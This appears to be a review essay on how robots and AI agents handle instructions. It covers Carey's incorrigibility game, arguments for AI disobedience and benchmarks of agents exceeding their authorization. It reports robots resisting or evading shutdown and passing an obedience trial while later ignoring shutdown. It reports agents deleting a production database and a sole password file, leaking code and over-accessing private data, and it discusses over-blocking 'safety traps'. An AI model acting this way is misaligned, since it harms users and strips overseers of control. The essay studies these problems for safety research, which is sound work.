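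A push has a direction and a force, so it gives the robot much more information than the word "coffee". When behaviour alone doesn't show what a person wants, the robot can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry a cup past a laptop at varying distances. The distance may vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them. It then says which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations.

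In a study with 12 people, naming the feature improved the preferences that the robot learned by about 2% of the possible range. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation and showing people what the robot would do both made the learned preferences slightly worse. The gain from naming the feature was small even though the experimenters had told everyone what mattered in the task and the robot always named the right feature. The robot can also name only features it already has, so it could ask the coffee drinker about sleep only if someone had put sleep on its list.

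### A sign error and an off switch

Programming errors, like missing features, can make a robot's model wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), Carey (2017) replied to both Berkeley papers with a game in which the programmers sometimes make a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In 10% of games, the robot's reward function has a plus sign where it should have a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 to the first group and 54 to the second. Both values are higher than the safe action's 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

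The faulty robot meets someone from the second group in 5% of games and causes them a loss of 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average value of the game is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. Carey made up these numbers, but any loss above 29 would also make the average negative.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, whatever the person orders. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. The payoff is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

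The protection lasts until the robot finds a way to avoid the switch. It has a reason to do so because a person might order a shutdown. A large reward for shutting down would remove this reason, but working robots would then shut down too, and the game would be worth 0. A simple version of Armstrong's utility indifference works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the robot gains slightly, for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

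Carey also found that a faulty robot can pass the ten-order trial. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. When the person orders the good one, the robot sees an order that it understands and would have obeyed. It passes the trial and then carries out the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

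Carey proposed a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides everything else when it detects the shutdown command. The rest of the robot should have no reason to remove the module and some slight reason to keep it, even if the robot's reward function, starting beliefs or list of actions is wrong. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not supply one.

The module would obey mistaken shutdown orders as well as justified ones. In Carey's game that is worth accepting, because stopping a working robot by mistake loses at most 2, while failing to stop a faulty one can lose 50. For a car in the fast lane of a motorway, the designer would first have to decide what "off" should mean.

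## How AI agents act when instructions leave room

The robots in the Berkeley papers calculate what a person probably wants. Today's AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and use other programs, don't use the papers' formulas. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this training doesn't encourage a model to stay unsure about its user's goals, and discourages it from asking about them. The agents' behaviour therefore can't confirm or refute the theorems. But they face the same choice between doing what someone said and what that person seems to want, and researchers have started to measure the results.

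### The case for refusing

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a blind handler's order to go forward when a car is coming. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI systems should have the same ability, and divides it into five steps. The assistant has a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the current order, infers the plan behind it, and checks that plan against the standing goal. If the two conflict, it can suggest an alternative, ask a question or override the order. By inferring the plan, a robot guide could object to a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage.

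The guide dog is a favourable case for disobedience because the handler clearly wants to avoid the car and the dog can see it. Mirsky notes that navigation has clear goals, clear rules and reliable sensor data, while surgery, education and mental health care often don't. Some of the other examples are less convincing, such as a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user may have had a good reason to dismiss it, and few lawyers would want software that edits a contract against their wishes.

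*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the dog and its handler mathematically. The handler proposes a step, and the dog either obeys or blocks it. If the dog blocks the step, they stay where they are. The handler can recognise a step that reaches the goal, but only the dog can tell harmful steps from harmless ones. The dog scores 1 for blocking a harmful step and −1 for blocking any other.

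Suppose the dog and its handler are in a square where every exit crosses a motorway. The dog blocks each attempt to leave, so the handler stays safe but never gets home. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap. The dog prefers it, because it earns a point for every crossing it blocks and nothing for getting the handler home. They argue that if a safe route exists from the start, the pair will still reach the goal when both play optimally, since the dog loses a point whenever it blocks a step that would get there. But this assumes that the surroundings never change and that the dog never misjudges a danger. It also seems unwise to reward an assistant for each danger it averts, since that gives it a reason to stay near danger.

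In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept that machines should sometimes refuse, but want them to give reasons and want people to have the last word in some situations. A user who accepts liability could overrule a refusal made for the user's own safety or on legal or ethical grounds, but not one that protects bystanders. For refusals that protect the machine itself or its schedule, they would allow an override in an emergency.

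This is a sensible starting point, though the categories are not yet settled. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users take risks with their own safety, but they say a blind handler should not be able to order a robot guide in front of a car. They also give the example of an assistant that refuses on ethical grounds to send phishing emails, and accepting liability for those emails would do little for the people who receive them.

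### What people gain when an assistant guesses

Assistants that act on inferred goals can save people work. In tests of Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, human players, like the simulated builder, needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player removed one extra block, it removed the other extra blocks.

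In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to operate a robot arm with a joystick. A language model listed goals the person might have, such as opening a cabinet, and the system judged which goal best fitted the person's joystick movements. It helped only when it put the probability of a goal above 80%, and even then it gave its own choice of movement a weight of 10% and the person's 90%. If the joystick movements matched none of the goals, the person had full control.

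With this system, people completed about as many tasks as they did without help, and in about the same time, but they spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred it to the alternatives. One alternative took over a whole subtask once it had selected a goal, but it often selected the wrong goal, and people lost time overriding it.

Other studies of shared control found similar gains. The system in *Assistron* (2026) halved the time users spent actively controlling a robot, although they did slightly better on the task with a plain joystick (96.3% against 91.3%). The least skilled users saved the most time. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot that users controlled through electrical signals from their muscles. By the last day, they finished tasks faster with assistance than without it, but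 a detection error helped add 1.25 minutes to one trial.

A wrong guess in these studies wasted seconds or minutes, and the user could usually see it and correct it. These conditions are close to Milli and colleagues' assumption that each act of disobedience can spoil only one round. However, agents with access to files and databases can do lasting damage.

### Spelling out what is allowed

In 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, along with backups stored in the same place. It did not ask anyone to confirm first. Jer Crane, who published a first-hand account, said the agent was running in the code editor Cursor on one of Anthropic's Claude models. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to test how often agents do more than a harmless request requires.

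In one test, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to a project, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five, whereas a careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest.

For each of 76 such tasks, Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent had permission to do. They ran Claude Code on both prompts with three models. Without the statement, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

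The researchers had picked these tasks by hand, and the effect was much smaller in a broader set. When they also randomly varied the files, wording and distractions, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Still, a test that spells out the limits may make an agent look safer than it would be with ordinary users, who rarely list everything they don't want.

Vague requests have a similar effect. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to private data in eight areas, including banking and health care, and counted how often they looked up more than a request required. An agent asked for an account balance, for example, might also fetch the transaction history. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all requiring the same minimum set of lookups. Agents barely exceeded that minimum for precise requests, but made about 2.7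 times as many lookups as necessary for vague ones.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues interpret this with a small expected-cost calculation. An agent should make a lookup if

probability that it is needed > cost of an unnecessary lookup / (cost of an unnecessary lookup + cost of missing a necessary one)

If missing a necessary lookup is four times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should make any lookup with more than a 20% chance of being needed. A vague request pushes more lookups over that threshold. The threshold is meant as a way to organise the results, not as a description of what happens inside the models, but it suggests a remedy, which is to penalise unnecessary access more heavily in training.

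Giving agents an exact list of permitted lookups almost eliminated unnecessary lookups without reducing the share of necessary ones they made. But when the list included extra items, agents used many of them. A designer would therefore need to know in advance exactly what each request required, which is much the same problem as writing down the right reward function.

### Asking before acting

Qu and colleagues also ran 500 tasks on four software frameworks that connect a model to files and tools. Three of them usually let the agent continue without asking, while OpenHands asks first. The table shows how often agents overstepped with each of three models, and the share of tasks each framework completed.

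| Framework | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one framework and 27.7% in another. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its caution had no obvious drawback, although its rates of overstepping leave out runs that timed out. It is only one framework, though, and may differ from the others in more than its tendency to ask. The overall rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, the automatic rules had caught every real case but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms.

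Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found a smaller difference between runs where the agent consulted the user and runs where it didn't. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code there from the user's account. Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% otherwise.

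This is an association, because Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't assign agents to ask or stay silent, and agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to notice. The difference did persist after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized step that an agent proposed, which favoured asking. In the off-switch game, waiting for approval helps because the robot learns something about the action from the person's decision, and it would learn much less from real people who approve requests without reading them.

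Asking an agent to justify its actions may not restrain it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues told some agents to justify each lookup before making it, and these agents made slightly more unnecessary lookups than before. Telling agents to remove the lookups they couldn't justify worked better. Justifying and removing together reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%, while the share of necessary lookups fell from 94% to 89%. Slavkovik and colleagues want agents to give reasons for a different purpose, so that a user can challenge a refusal.

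### More capable models

Agents in Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests overstepped their limits about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). Higher stakes also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorized action did direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents took it in 17.9% of runs when it did harm and 20.8% when it didn't, a gap that could be due to chance. By contrast, a robot that calculated expected values would hold back more as the damage from a wrong guess grew.

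Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found that models that were better at their tasks overstepped more. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent writing a follow-up email could use the contact details it had been given or search a manager's mailbox for more. The models that completed at least 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, while three Llama models that completed 27% to 63% overstepped in 3% to 17%.

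Some of this gap arises because an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Model size alone doesn't explain it, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less often than one that was under a tenth of its size. The shortcuts usually weren't necessary either, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

Making agents plan first was not a good solution. When one Qwen model used a framework that separates planning from acting, its rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs that stayed within the limits also fell, from 94% to 23%. The model became safer largely by becoming less useful, like the underconfident robot in the off-switch paper.

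Zhang, Li and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping, but three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, so there was little variation in ability that could reveal one. Cao and colleagues also chose their tasks differently, keeping one only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, or if a person reviewed it after repeated failures. Their rates therefore indicate how agents respond to temptation and don't show how often agents overstep in everyday work.

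### Extra help that people want

People sometimes want an AI agent to do more than they literally asked for. Zhang, Wan and colleagues distinguish what a request literally covers, what the user would like, and what is safe to allow in a real product. They had people judge 340 lookups that went beyond the literal request. People considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. They wanted 15.6% of the extra lookups for vague requests but none for precise ones, where 93.3% were unwanted.

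By these figures, extra lookups would be worthwhile on average only if a welcome one did about six times as much good as an unwelcome one did harm, or about four times as much for vague requests. The benefit might be that large relative to the harm when an assistant finds a restaurant's opening hours along with its address, but this seems unlikely when it opens medical records.

The four benchmarks count how often agents exceed limits that researchers set. They don't measure the autonomy advantage, which would also require estimating how much each extra action helps or harms the user. They therefore can't show whether users would be better off with a strictly literal agent. They also can't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to give agents opportunities to overstep.

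Zhang, Li and colleagues would object to judging agents only by results. They describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete, but the agent archives and deletes some itself. They count this as a failure even though Emily loses nothing she needed, because she had kept the decision for herself. Milli and colleagues' model can't represent this objection. Its reward doesn't depend on the order itself, so a person in the model can't mind being overruled when the robot gets the answer right.
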